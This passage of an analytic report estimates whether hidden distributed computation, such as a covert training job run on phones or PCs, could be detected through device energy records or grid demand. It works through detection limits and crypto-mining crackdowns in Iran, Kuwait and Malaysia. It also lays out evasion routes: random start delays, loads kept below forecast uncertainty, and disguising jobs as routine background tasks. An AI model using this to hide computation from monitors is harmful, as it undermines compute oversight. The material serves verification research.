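Jobs that split into independent pieces avoid nearly all of the connection losses. SETI@home's work units needed very little data, so a similar job that also used 3.2 gigabytes of memory would run at about 141 petaFLOP/s on a million phones, or 6% of their peak. At that rate, a hidden job running at 1 exaFLOP/s would need about 7 million phones, or about one in every 900 shipped over the five years.

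Recruiting that many devices may be harder than overcoming any of the technical limits. Epoch AI uses Folding@home's peak of 2.43 exaFLOP/s to judge how large a volunteer training network could become. It calculates that 100 days at that rate would give 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4. Using Zimmerman and colleagues' lower estimate of the peak would cut that total by more than half.

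### A projection to 2050

Shiller, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, projected the world's stock of AI chips to estimate how many AI systems with mind-like traits could run on it. His five scenarios for 2050 range from 1 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP/s. In the moderate scenario, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles four times in about 13 years and spending on chips grows to around $1 trillion a year, bringing the stock to about 3 × 10^25 FLOP/s.

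The lowest scenario assumes that chips stop improving and annual production never grows. It already looks out of date, since 50 million H100-equivalents amount to 1 × 10^23 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision.

Shiller counts only data-center chips. If smartphone speed keeps growing by 20% a year, the rate Shen and colleagues give, and sales stay level, five years' worth of phones would have a combined peak of about 1 × 10^24 FLOP/s in 2050. That is ten times the computing power of the AI chips in Shiller's lowest scenario but only 3% of that in the moderate one. The comparison mixes numerical precisions, and the growth rate may not hold for 26 years.

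Shiller acknowledges that leaving out other hardware probably makes his totals too low. He still expects data centers to do most of the computing for such AI systems, even if they hold only a fraction of the world's capacity, because their chips are easier to keep busy. He imagines one future in which everyone carries a cutting-edge chip in their phone but uses it only once every five or ten minutes.

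## How much do phones and PCs already compute in the background?

Phones and PCs run AI models and maintenance jobs that the user didn't start. This background work is part of the baseline for any search for hidden computation, and it is likely to grow as more devices include neural processors.

### What a neural processor does

An AI model produces its output by multiplying and adding huge quantities of stored numbers. A general processor can do this, but it must also be able to run a spreadsheet or a web browser. It spends much of its energy fetching instructions and determining which to run next. A neural processor contains blocks of multipliers that follow the same instruction together, so they share this overhead. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, point out that such specialised chips have fewer uses.

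Neural processors also use short numbers. The energy needed to multiply two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length in bits, so a 4-bit multiplication uses about a sixteenth as much as a 16-bit one.

Moving data often takes more energy than the arithmetic. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit operation uses about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and that fetching one bit from main memory uses about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, over 500 times as much as the operation. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) reports a similar gap for longer numbers, with 1.31 picojoules for a 32-bit operation and about 1,300 for a 64-bit fetch. Neural processors save energy by keeping numbers close to the multipliers and reusing them.

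*Energy-Efficient On-Device RAG on a Mobile NPU* (2026) measured the energy a Dell laptop used to index Wikipedia passages and answer questions from them. The whole system used 12.3 times as much energy for indexing with the main processor as with the neural processor, and 4 times as much for answering. The graphics processor used 6.5 times as much energy as the neural processor. *EnerInfer* (2026) reports that most commercial systems use the neural processor because running AI on a phone's graphics processor can slow down the screen.

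The neural processor has less of an advantage when the device has to wait for its memory. In one test in *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (2026), a neural processor read a prompt at 1,039 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 52 for the main processor. But it wrote the answer at 12.6 tokens per second, slightly slower than the main processor's 13.6. Writing each token requires fetching most of the model from memory again, and faster multiplication doesn't speed up the fetching.

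### From a milliwatt to several watts

A phone does its constant background work on small circuits and wakes the larger ones only when needed. In Apple's system for recognising "Siri" and "Hey Siri", a low-power processor runs a small neural network all day on sound from the microphone and discards anything that doesn't resemble either phrase. A possible match wakes the main processor, where a larger model checks the recording and another compares the voice with the owner's. Qualcomm's *Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 product brief*, which describes a chip for Android phones, lists two "micro" neural processors for sound and sensors in addition to the main neural processor.

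The power figures below are rough assumptions.

| Part of the phone | Power while running | Energy if it ran all year |
|---|---|---|
| Always-on listening circuit | 1 milliwatt | 0.009 kWh |
| Main neural processor | 2 watts | 18 kWh |
| Whole chip under heavy load | 6 watts | 53 kWh |

A year of listening takes less energy than one full battery charge. The figure for the whole chip is consistent with *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, which measured 0.11 to 0.14 joules per token for a 1-billion-parameter model running on phones' graphics processors. At the speeds the model reached, that implies a power draw of roughly 2 to 9 watts.

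Manufacturers rate neural processors by their peak low-precision operations per second. Apple advertises 35 trillion for the iPhone 15 Pro, and Microsoft requires at least 40 trillion for Copilot+ PCs. CNX Software's *Qualcomm Snapdragon Wear Elite wearable platform offers 5G RedCap, WiFi 6* (2026) lists up to 12 trillion for a Qualcomm chip for wearables such as watches.

### What runs without a request

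Phones listen for a wake phrase and, usually while charging, sort new photos by the faces and objects in them. Phones and PCs also install updates, back up files and rebuild search indexes.

More recently, phones and PCs have begun to run language models. Apple's 2026 models include two that run on the device, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 20 billion. The larger one stays in flash storage, and the device loads only the 1 to 4 billion parameters that a request needs. Google's equivalent, Gemini Nano, was available on over 140 million devices by April, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026). Microsoft's Copilot+ PCs have a small language model called Phi Silica and an optional feature, Recall, that saves snapshots of the screen and makes them searchable. These models do much of their work on request, but they do some tasks, such as summarising notifications, automatically.

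Counterpoint Research's *GenAI Smartphone Share to Rise to 45% of Global Shipments in 2026* (2026) forecasts that 45% of the phones shipped in 2026 will be capable of generative AI, up from 36% in 2025. Cumulative shipments of these phones were on course to pass 1 billion by the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint's *GenAI Smartphone Cumulative Shipments Surpass 500 Million* (2025). Many other phones also have neural processors but are not powerful enough to count as generative AI phones.

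PCs with AI hardware are spreading more slowly than forecast. Gartner (2025) expected them to make up 31% of the PC market in 2025 and 55% in 2026. After memory prices soared, Gartner (2026) delayed its forecast for reaching 50% to 2028 and predicted that consumers would keep their PCs 20% longer. PC shipments fell by 21% in the third quarter of 2026 (Kang, 2026).

Shipments are a poor measure of use, because Counterpoint Research sees a clear gap between the number of phones that can run generative AI and the number whose owners regularly use it. The newest AI models are also available on few phones at first. In August 2026, Google listed only seven phones that supported Gemini Nano 4, according to Android Authority's *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (2026).

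### How much electricity do the devices use?

Shipments and battery sizes allow a rough estimate for phones. Counterpoint Research expects 1.08 billion phones to ship in 2026, 13.9% fewer than in 2025, which implies about 1.25 billion that year. Adding the 2023 and 2024 shipments that Shen and colleagues used gives 4.7 billion phones from 2023 to 2026. Some of these have broken and some older phones still work, so 5 billion in use is a reasonable guess.

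If a typical phone battery holds 15 watt-hours, its owner uses 80% of that each day, and charging wastes a fifth of the electricity, the phone draws 15 watt-hours a day from the wall, or about 5.5 kWh a year. Five billion phones would then use about 27 terawatt-hours a year, which is about 0.1% of world electricity use and an average of 3.1 gigawatts. For comparison, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the power capacity of AI data centers at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

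PCs probably use several times as much electricity as phones. Gartner's figures imply a market of about 250 million PCs in 2025. If PCs last five years and average 100 kWh a year each, which is between a lightly used laptop and an always-on desktop, together they use about 125 terawatt-hours a year, or nearly 0.5% of the world's electricity.

AI accounts for only a small part of a phone's energy use. *Accelerating Mobile Language Model via Speculative Decoding and NPU-Coordinated Execution* (2025) reports measurements of 54 to 57 joules per request for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A hundred such requests a day, probably far more than most phones handle now, would use 1.5 watt-hours from the battery, an eighth of what the phone uses daily. If all 5 billion phones handled that many, they would use about 3.5 terawatt-hours a year.

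If background computing grew until phones used twice as much electricity as they do today, each phone would draw an extra 0.6 watts on average. World electricity use would rise by about 0.1%, a twentieth of the 2% wall calculated for a baseline uncertain by 1%. But the extra 3.1 gigawatts could run more than 70 machines like LineShine.

### A rising baseline

An observer who could measure the electricity used by phones alone would still have to know how much of it was ordinary. If that baseline may be wrong by 10% either way, a job that uses up to about 19% as much electricity as the baseline can go undetected, by the same formula as before, ρ − 1/ρ.

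| Ordinary use | Average power | Largest job that could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Phones today | 3.1 GW | 0.6 GW |
| Phones, if their use doubles | 6.2 GW | 1.2 GW |
| PCs today | 14 GW | 2.7 GW |

A job hidden among today's phones could already draw as much power as 14 LineShines. If ordinary use doubles and the observer's percentage error stays the same, a job twice as large can go undetected.

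The baseline could be hard to know to within 10%, because a software update can change it within days. Google says that Gemini Nano 4 uses up to 60% less battery than the previous version. If a phone switched to the new model and a hidden job used the energy saved, the phone's total energy use would stay the same.

The companies that make operating systems can detect hidden computation much better than an outside observer can. Their software records which programs use the processor and the battery, and many owners agree to send diagnostic reports. A company can compare phones of the same model running the same version of the software, which removes much of the uncertainty about what is normal. Even the records of a single phone could reveal a hidden program that drew 3 watts for six hours a night, because it would use 18 watt-hours, one and a half times what the phone normally uses in a day.

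These records show which program used the energy but not why, so a game with a hidden job inside it could pass for a demanding game. Malicious software with full control of a device could falsify the records. If the operating-system maker itself ran the job, perhaps under government orders, it could disguise it as photo indexing or an update. Outsiders would then depend on records held by the organisation they suspected.

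### How far can energy per operation fall?

How much computing fits under any of these limits depends on how many operations a device performs per joule. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that this number doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. For leading AI chips, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found a doubling about every two years. It lists the H100 at up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit FLOP per joule, or about 0.7 picojoules per FLOP.

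Ho and colleagues estimated the limit for CMOS, the type of circuit in nearly all current chips. Their model adds the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them:

energy per FLOP = Q × N + C × L × N × V².

Here N is the number of transistors that switch, and Q is the heat each one gives off. In the model, each switch has one wire, with length L, voltage V and capacitance C per unit of length (a measure of how much charge the wire takes). Q has a minimum because random thermal motion would corrupt the stored bits if the energy were too low. Halving the voltage cuts the wire energy to a quarter. Ho and colleagues considered 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today.

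The limit was estimated by giving each quantity a plausible range and drawing random values from the ranges many times. The central estimate was 207 times the H100's efficiency, or about 3.4 femtojoules per 16-bit operation (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule). One standard deviation is a factor of five, so a limit of 40 or 1,000 times the H100's efficiency would also be plausible. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, a 207-fold improvement would take about 16 years. Whole devices may improve less, because the estimate is based mainly on wires inside the arithmetic unit and leaves out the energy needed to move data to and from main memory.

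Two newer papers suggest that ordinary chips have less room to improve. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a floor of around 100 femtojoules per operation, only seven times better than the H100. It cites Ho and colleagues in support, but their own estimate for 16-bit operations is about 30 times lower. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) places the range from 1 to 100 femtojoules beyond digital CMOS, so reaching it would take a different kind of device. That range is 100 to 10,000 times below what whole systems use today.

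Every test based on energy becomes weaker as efficiency improves. Suppose a job roughly the size of GPT-4's training, 2 × 10^25 FLOP, were spread over a million phones for 100 days. At the H100's peak efficiency, each phone would use about 4 kWh, more than twice its ordinary consumption over that time. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the efficiency limit, it would use 19 watt-hours, little more than one full charge. Even if communication losses made the job ten times larger, each phone would need less than 2 extra watt-hours a day, about an eighth of what it normally draws from the outlet.

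## Could a grid operator see it in total electricity demand?

A grid operator balances electricity supply and demand across a region or country. It knows total use better than anyone else and forecasts it every day. A gap between forecast and actual demand could be a sign of hidden computation, but ordinary gaps are as large as the power draw of millions of computers.

### How operators forecast demand

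Operators work out demand by adding imports to the output of power stations and subtracting exports. They don't read every customer's meter in real time.

To forecast tomorrow's total demand, an operator starts with the usual demand for that hour, day of the week and season, then adjusts it for the expected weather, since a hot afternoon means more air conditioning. Many forecasts also use recent demand, so if the past few days ran 1% above the usual level, tomorrow's forecast goes up too. ERCOT, the operator for most of Texas, publishes an hourly forecast for the next seven days. It uses separate weather forecasts for different zones of the state, according to its *Load Forecast* page.

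*Forecasting Forum* (2026), a presentation by California's grid operator, CAISO, uses the term "conforming load" for demand that follows the weather and the calendar. CAISO models other loads separately and keeps them out of the historical data so that they don't distort the forecast, but it can only do this for loads it knows about.

The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. For n hours, it is

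MAPE = (100/n) × Σ |forecast − actual| / actual.

Suppose demand is 100 GW in each of two hours and the forecasts are 98 and 103 GW. The first forecast is 2% too low and the second is 3% too high, so the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is 2.5%. On average, the forecasts are only 0.5% too high, because the two errors partly cancel. A lasting hidden load would push the errors in one direction, but the MAPE doesn't measure direction.

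The table gives recent average errors for forecasts made a day ahead. PJM operates the grid in all or part of 13 eastern US states and Washington, DC.

| System | Period | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| PJM | October 2025 | 1.02% |
| PJM | December 2025 | 1.78% |
| PJM | July 2026 | 1.60% |
| CAISO's day-ahead market areas | From 1 May 2026 | About 2.3% |
| Great Britain | July 2026 | 813 MW |

The PJM figures come from three editions of the *System Operations Report*, by Smith and Kimmel (2025), Smith and Kimmel (January 2026) and Smoker and Kimmel (2026). In July 2026, PJM's forecast for the busiest hour was wrong by more than 3% on seven days. Smoker and Kimmel attribute all seven errors to the weather, which on two of those days included smoke and lower temperatures.

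*Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026), from Britain's national operator NESO, gives an average forecast error of 813 MW for the month. That was 2.6% of the month's highest demand and 6.3% of its lowest. The largest error was 4.1 GW, five times the average. Over the previous five years, the average error for July was 525 MW. NESO blames the weather, solar power and problems with its own computer systems.

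ERCOT's *Forecast Variability Report* (2026) rates the risk that Texas's electricity demand two days ahead will exceed the forecast. It labels a potential error below 1,500 MW "low" and one above 3,000 MW "high". Demand averaged 64,304 MW in July 2025, according to Potomac Economics' *ERCOT Wholesale Electricity Market Monthly Report* (2026), so an error of 2.3% of that average would still count as low.

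### How many devices fit inside a 2% error?

On a system with a demand of 100 GW, which is roughly the size of PJM, a 2% error is 2 GW.

| Device | Extra power while computing | Devices that together draw 2 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency mining machine | 3 kW | 670,000 |
| Gaming PC | 300 W | 6.7 million |
| Phone | 3 W | 670 million |

PJM's region has about 67 million people, so 670 million phones would be ten for every resident. Even if every resident had one phone running a hidden job at 3 watts, the phones would add only 0.2 GW, or 0.2% of demand, which is much less than the usual forecast error. Gaming PCs could in principle add 2 GW, but that would take one for every ten residents.

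A load of 2 GW wouldn't stand out in a single hour, because 2% is the average error and the error is larger in many hours. If the errors follow a bell curve, an average error of 2 GW corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.5 GW. To exceed three standard deviations, the load would have to reach 7.5 GW, which is the power drawn by 25 million gaming PCs.

### Does waiting help?

Averaging more readings reduces the random part of the error. If the observer takes one reading a day and the errors on different days are independent, the random error in the average falls from 2.5 GW to 2.5/√365, or 0.13 GW, after a year. Three times that is 0.4 GW, so an observer who knew the baseline exactly could notice 1.3 million gaming PCs.

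But nobody knows the baseline exactly. In Texas, according to Potomac Economics, average demand was 4.4% lower in February 2026 than a year earlier, but 9.3% higher in March. Over the first five months of the year it rose by 1.6%, or about 850 MW, which is as much as 2.8 million gaming PCs would add. The total alone can't show how much of that increase came from the weather, new factories, data centers or hidden computers. An observer would have to estimate the effect of each known cause, and averaging more months of data wouldn't remove the errors in those estimates.

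These mistakes produce the wall described earlier. Let B be the observer's best estimate of the baseline, and suppose the true baseline could be anywhere from B/r to rB.

Even after averaging has removed the random error, a hidden load H is certain to show only if the lowest possible total with it exceeds the highest possible total without it:

B/r + H > rB, so H > (r − 1/r)B.

| Baseline known to within | r | Load certain to show on a 100 GW system | Gaming PCs at 300 W |
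|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.001 | 0.2 GW | 0.7 million |
| 0.5% | 1.005 | 1.0 GW | 3.3 million |
| 1% | 1.01 | 2.0 GW | 6.6 million |
| 2% | 1.02 | 4.0 GW | 13 million |
| 5% | 1.05 | 9.8 GW | 33 million |

The limit is about twice the uncertainty, but a lucky observer may detect a smaller load. If r is 1.01 and the true baseline is exactly 100 GW, any load above 1 GW pushes the total past the highest level the observer thinks possible without hidden computation.

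The limit for r = 1.01 equals the 2 GW forecast error in the earlier example only by coincidence. The forecast error comes mostly from uncertainty about tomorrow's weather and shrinks with averaging, while the limit comes from not knowing the usual level of demand.

### From radio noise to electricity demand

Tandra and Sahai derived the SNR wall for radio receivers. The simplest detector compares the total power on a channel with the noise power expected when nobody is transmitting, so uncertainty about that noise power limits the detector in the same way.

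This also applies to electricity because a hidden load, like a radio signal, adds to a total whose ordinary level is uncertain. A radio receiver whose noise power is uncertain by 1 decibel, or 26%, has a wall at 46% of the noise power. Grid operators know ordinary demand far more precisely, but they would be looking for a much smaller addition.

The comparison with radio is weaker in other ways too. Radio engineers can test a receiver in the laboratory to find limits for its noise, but someone observing a power grid has to choose r by judgement. If the observer's limits are wrong, a new factory could look like proof of hidden computation. Radio engineers also often know some feature of the transmission, such as a fixed tone, and can search for it, whereas someone looking for a hidden job usually won't know its schedule.

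A grid operator has the advantage of seeing how total demand changes over time. The detection limit applies to a detector that uses only the level of that total, so a load too small to show in the annual average might still show when it starts or stops.

### How a steady load disappears into the forecast

Forecasting models estimate normal demand from past demand. CAISO gives the example of a model trained on data from 2022 to the present. If demand has grown, such a model tends to underestimate it, because most of its data come from years with lower demand.

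The same would happen with hidden computation. Suppose a steady 2 GW load started a year ago and a simple model gives equal weight to the past four years of data. The model's baseline would include about a quarter of the load, so its forecast would be roughly 1.5 GW too low. After another three years, all of the data would include the load and the error would be gone. A model that relies heavily on the past few days would include the load in its forecasts within days.

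Grid operators need an accurate demand forecast to decide which power stations to run, so if actual demand keeps exceeding the forecast, they correct the forecasting model whether or not they know the cause.

An investigator might be able to use ERCOT's backcasts, which rerun its current forecasting model with the weather that actually occurred. This removes errors caused by the weather forecast and leaves the model's own errors. A new hidden load would be easier to find among those, but a load that had been running throughout the training period would not show up, because the model's predictions would already include it.

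A gradual start is also hard to see. If a hidden job recruited a million gaming PCs over 90 days, about as fast as Folding@home grew in 2020, demand would rise by only 3.3 MW a day.

A sudden stop is much easier to notice. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) describes a case in Virginia, which is mostly in PJM's region. A lightning arrestor failed on a transmission line and about 1,500 MW of data center load suddenly dropped off the grid. The loss was smaller than many of PJM's ordinary forecast errors, but it led to a formal review by the organisation that oversees grid reliability in North America.

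Operators can notice sudden changes in demand because total demand normally varies little from one second to the next, and because a sudden change shifts the grid's frequency. When load disappears, power stations briefly produce too much, their generators speed up, and the frequency of the alternating current rises. According to Texas RE, a change of 2,127 MW moves the Texas grid's frequency by 0.1 Hz, so a million gaming PCs stopping together would raise it by about 0.014 Hz. If a job the size of LineShine, at 42 MW, stopped, the frequency would rise by 0.002 Hz, which is too small to distinguish from the grid's ordinary fluctuations.

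Whoever ran a hidden job could easily avoid a simultaneous start by having each device start after a random delay. Sudden stops are harder to prevent, since a security update or a national internet shutdown, like the one in Iran, could interrupt many devices at once.

An unusual daily pattern is another possible clue. During the football World Cup, NESO could clearly see British demand fall during play and rise at half-time and full-time. Each household's contribution was small, but millions of people acted together and NESO knew the match times. A job that ran on phones and PCs between midnight and six would also have a regular pattern. But its operators could choose a different schedule, and the overnight rise would look ordinary because electric cars and home batteries also charge at night.

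### How operators account for rooftop solar

Grid operators already deal with rooftop solar, a large source of electricity that they can't measure directly. When the panels supply the house below, the house takes less from the grid, so the operator sees lower demand instead of more generation. The American Public Power Association (2026) quotes New England's operator, ISO-NE, as writing that such panels and home batteries "are not visible to the ISO-NE control room". ISO-NE's *Final 2026 DER Forecast* (2026) notes that they nevertheless affect the demand ISO-NE observes.

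Solar generation is large enough to change when grid demand is lowest. *System & Market Operations Report* (George, 2026) records that New England's lowest demand in June 2026 came in the hour before noon, whereas traditionally it came at night. The Franklin Observer's *Regional Demand for Electricity Expected to Rise Sharply* reports that the region's demand reached a record low of 5,318 MW on 20 April 2025 because of mild weather and rooftop solar generation. In Britain, solar output peaked at 15.8 GW on 12 July 2026, and demand on the national grid fell that day to 12.9 GW, the lowest of the month.

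Operators can estimate the output of solar panels because it depends on sunshine, which they can observe. Suppose two working days have the same temperature, but one is clear and the other overcast. If demand at noon is 3 GW lower on the clear day but demand at night is the same, the panels are the likely reason. Operators can check their estimate against the number of panels installed, which they often know from subsidy schemes and applications to connect to the grid.

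George gives an estimated average output of 1,867 MW for New England's behind-the-meter solar panels in June, including nights, and notes that about two-thirds of such solar has historically been missing from the metered supply. The missing portion would be around 1,200 MW, or 9% of the region's average load, which is more than four times the limit for a baseline known to within 1%.

Even so, NESO says solar affects the accuracy of its demand forecast more than anything else. Its newer solar models work well under clear or fully overcast skies but less well when conditions change. A hidden computing job would be harder to estimate, because no register lists the devices running it and its power use need not follow the weather.

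Measured electricity use also depends on what the operator counts. George gives two figures for New England's average load in June 2026, 13,783 MW and 13,034 MW. The higher figure uses billing-quality meters and includes some small generators that the lower, live figure leaves out. An observer who mixed up the two series would be off by more than 5%, enough to hide a real load of 700 MW or suggest one that doesn't exist.

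### Cryptocurrency mining in the United States

The US Energy Information Administration's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) estimated that cryptocurrency miners used 25 to 91 of the 3,900 terawatt-hours of electricity the country consumed in 2023, or 0.6% to 2.3%. The agency collects the national electricity statistics, but it didn't get this estimate by looking for unexplained demand in them.

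The EIA based its estimate of US use on a University of Cambridge index, which estimates Bitcoin's worldwide electricity use from the hash rate and the efficiency of mining machines. The index's estimate for 2023 was 67 to 240 terawatt-hours. The EIA multiplied both figures by 38%, which was the US share of mining in January 2022, the latest month available.

As a check, the EIA listed mining sites using company reports, news articles and other sources. It found 137 sites and could establish the maximum power draw of 101, which totaled 10,275 MW. If these 101 sites averaged 80% of that, they would use about 70 terawatt-hours a year, which is within the range of the first estimate.

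The EIA's low and high estimates for cryptocurrency mining differ by 66 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 7.5 GW. That difference equals the power used by 25 million gaming PCs, even though much of the industry is in large buildings whose owners publish accounts. If the EIA had known ordinary US demand to within 1%, the detection limit would have been about 2% of consumption, and only the top of its range for mining exceeds that. Even someone looking for the miners might therefore not have found them in the total.

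The EIA said miners are hard to track because their equipment ranges from single workstations to huge data centers, they are mixed in with millions of other customers, and they move to wherever electricity is cheap. It planned to require mining companies to report their electricity use every month from February to July 2024. The campaign group Earthjustice says in *Cryptocurrency Miners Need to Report their Energy Use* that several companies sued and the survey stopped.

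Mining did show up clearly in EIA records for five small power plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania. Their combined output rose sharply after miners moved in during 2021, and a growing share of the electricity was used on site. The plants had produced much less before, so there was little ordinary use to hide the change. The EIA also knew where to look because press articles and company reports had already linked the plants to mining.

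## What happened when utilities searched for hidden crypto miners?

Electricity companies look for cryptocurrency miners who steal electricity or run machines illegally, but rarely for other hidden computers. Iran attracts many of these miners because customers there pay about a tenth of what their electricity costs to produce, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* (2025).

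Mining machines run day and night. Hadi Sefidmou, who heads Iran's oversight of mining, says a machine draws 2 to 3.5 kilowatts on average and uses as much electricity as 12 Iranian households.

### Iran's internet outage in June 2025

Iran restricted its internet during the 12-day war with Israel. A miner without a connection can't receive new transactions or report a successful guess, so a long enough outage should stop mining. Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran’s power shortage* (2025) reports that national electricity demand fell by 2,400 MW during the outage. The state grid company, Tavanir, attributed the fall to more than 900,000 illegal machines shutting down.

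Tavanir has published several pairs of figures that can be used to check the arithmetic. Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown* reports the seizures by early 2025 and the estimate of machines still running, and the Iranian newspaper Farhikhtegan (2026) reports the later seizures.

| Group of machines | Number | Total power | Power per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
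| Seized by early 2025 | 240,000 | 800 MW | 3.3 kW |
| Seized by December 2025 | 300,000 | 1,000 MW | 3.3 kW |
| Estimated to be still running, early 2025 | 700,000 | 2,000 MW | 2.9 kW |
| Said to have stopped in June 2025 | 900,000 | 2,400 MW | 2.7 kW |

At 3.3 kilowatts each, 720,000 machines would account for the whole fall. The lower figure of 2.7 kilowatts is within Sefidmou's range, so the claim is possible, but the 900,000 figure isn't independent evidence. Mohammad Allahdad, the Tavanir deputy in charge of the campaign against illegal mining, described the fall as equal to the consumption of 900,000 machines. He apparently got that number by dividing the fall by an assumed power draw.

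The fall is evidence, but the war is an obvious alternative explanation, because it closed workplaces and many people left Tehran. Tavanir equates 2,000 MW with 5% of national consumption, so 2,400 MW is about 6%. By the earlier detection-limit formula, an observer would have to know ordinary demand to within 3% to be certain that a load of this size was there, and nobody could have known it that well in a country under air attack.

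The timing of the fall in electricity demand could show whether miners or the war caused it. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that tracks shutdowns, records that internet traffic dropped to about a quarter of normal on 13 June, when the war began. It fell to about 3% on 18 June, partly recovered on 21 June and returned fully on 25 June. Mining needs little data, so many machines may have kept running until the 18th. A sudden fall in demand on the afternoon of the 18th would therefore suggest miners were the cause, whereas a fall that began on the 13th would suggest the war was. Allahdad told Energy Press that the fall was "up to 2,400 megawatts" on the days without internet, which gives its maximum but not its timing.

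### The outages of 2026

Iran cut the internet again during protests in January 2026. Tavanir said that demand fell by at least 1,300 MW on 9 January as illegal machines shut down. That was little more than half the fall in June. Seizures explain little of the difference, because Tavanir's count of seized machines rose by only about 48,000 between April and December 2025. At 3.3 kW each, those machines would draw about 160 MW.

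Farhikhtegan tried to confirm the January figure by comparing that day's peak demand with the peak on the same date a year earlier. Demand had dropped from 45,000 to 37,000 MW, but it would take 2.4 million mining machines to account for that 8,000 MW, far more than Tavanir believes exist. The earlier date was a Wednesday, while 9 January 2026 was a Friday, Iran's weekly day off, and the newspaper acknowledges that business closures may have contributed. From the next day, peak demand was back at 43,000 to 45,000 MW although the internet was still off, and the newspaper suggests colder weather was the reason. If ordinary demand can rise by 6,000 MW overnight, the newspaper can't use these totals to confirm that 1,300 MW of mining had stopped.

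A much longer internet outage began on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with the United States and Israel, and lasted until 26 May. SBS's *'An old move'* puts access to the global internet at roughly 1% of its pre-war level. Tavanir does not seem to have published a figure for mining during those 88 days, and one would be hard to interpret because the war also shut down factories. Mobarakeh Steel, one of the country's largest industrial plants, stopped production completely in April after air strikes, according to *Iranians Have 'Become Poor' As War Shatters Already Reeling Economy*. The energy minister reported spare generating capacity that month, but idle factories could explain it just as well as idle miners could.

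The reconnection on 26 May was probably the better opportunity to detect mining, because it did not coincide with the start of a war. A jump in electricity demand within hours of the internet's return would have been fairly good evidence of mining. The search continued after the outage, and The National's *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (2026) describes officials still offering rewards for tips in June.

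Prime's *В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей* (2026) reports that Iran's parliament approved the first article of a bill against unauthorised mining on 2 December 2026. Offenders would lose their equipment and pay two to four times the value of the energy they used, and repeat offenders could go to prison. The vote covered only that article, so it did not make the whole bill law.

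### Small farms or large ones?

Tavanir says the illegal machines are in 70,000 to 80,000 "farms", or groups of mining machines. That averages about ten machines per farm, which together draw some 33 kilowatts. Seizures in Alborz province from March to June 2025 are consistent with this, with 168 machines found in 26 farms.

The news site IranWire disputes this. It quotes someone in the mining industry who says that ordinary people and even private companies can't get enough electricity to run and cool so many machines. IranWire argues that only industrial-scale operations could use this much electricity, and points to reports linking large mines to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a powerful branch of Iran's armed forces.

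The total doesn't prove this, since 75,000 workshops with ten machines each would use just as much electricity. The seizures don't rule it out, because a power company's inspectors can enter an abandoned factory more easily than a military site.

The fall in demand during the internet outages may not have included every mine, because any mine with a protected connection could have kept running. In posts collected by Digital Impact Lab (2026) in *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*, Iranians complained that institutions tied to the IRGC stayed online while everyone else lost access. Some of those posts look coordinated, but *The price of access* also found that the 2026 restrictions did not cut global connectivity uniformly.

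### Kuwait's constant loads

Kuwait's electricity ministry noticed an unusual rise in consumption in April 2025 and sent inspectors house to house in Al-Wafrah, a residential area in the south. Arab Times' *100 Homes in Al-Wafra Caught Using Power for Crypto Mining* (2025) reports that about 100 mining homes stood out because their consumption was very high and hardly varied between day and night or from season to season. Air conditioning dominates household demand in Kuwait, so a home that uses as much electricity on a winter night as on a summer afternoon is very odd.

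Some of the homes used over 100,000 kWh in March, about 20 times as much as their neighbours. That averages 134 kilowatts over the month, compared with under 7 for a neighbour. The difference could run 38 machines at 3.3 kilowatts each. The monthly total was enough to raise suspicion, so the ministry didn't need load disaggregation to find a load that large.

The communications regulator helped by tracking internet addresses linked to mining. The Times Kuwait's *MEW cuts power supply to crypto mining homes, amid legal crackdown* reports that miners often paid their bills on time to avoid attention, so payment records would not have helped much.

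After the raids, consumption in Al-Wafrah fell by 55%, according to ministry figures in GDN Online. This is better evidence than the Iranian totals because the ministry had identified the homes before consumption dropped, and the weather was getting hotter, which normally pushes consumption up.

If all 100 homes had used as much power as the heaviest users, their mining would have drawn 12.7 MW. Kuwait's national demand peaks at around 17,000 MW, so the same load that made up over half of local demand was less than 0.1% of national demand.

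### Drones and tip-offs in Malaysia and Mexico

Malaysia's national electricity company, Tenaga Nasional, found 13,827 premises suspected of illegal crypto mining between 2020 and August 2025. DW's *Southeast Asia grows wary of crypto mining* (2025) puts the company's losses from stolen electricity at over $1 billion. Saaidal Razalli Azzuhri, a telecoms expert at the University of Malaya, considers that a lower bound because it leaves out undiscovered sites.

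At an assumed price of 10 US cents per kWh, $1 billion would buy 10 terawatt-hours, an average of about 200 MW over the period. That is around 1% of peninsular Malaysia's peak demand of roughly 20,000 MW. An observer who knew the baseline to within 1% could not have been sure of detecting the extra load in total demand.

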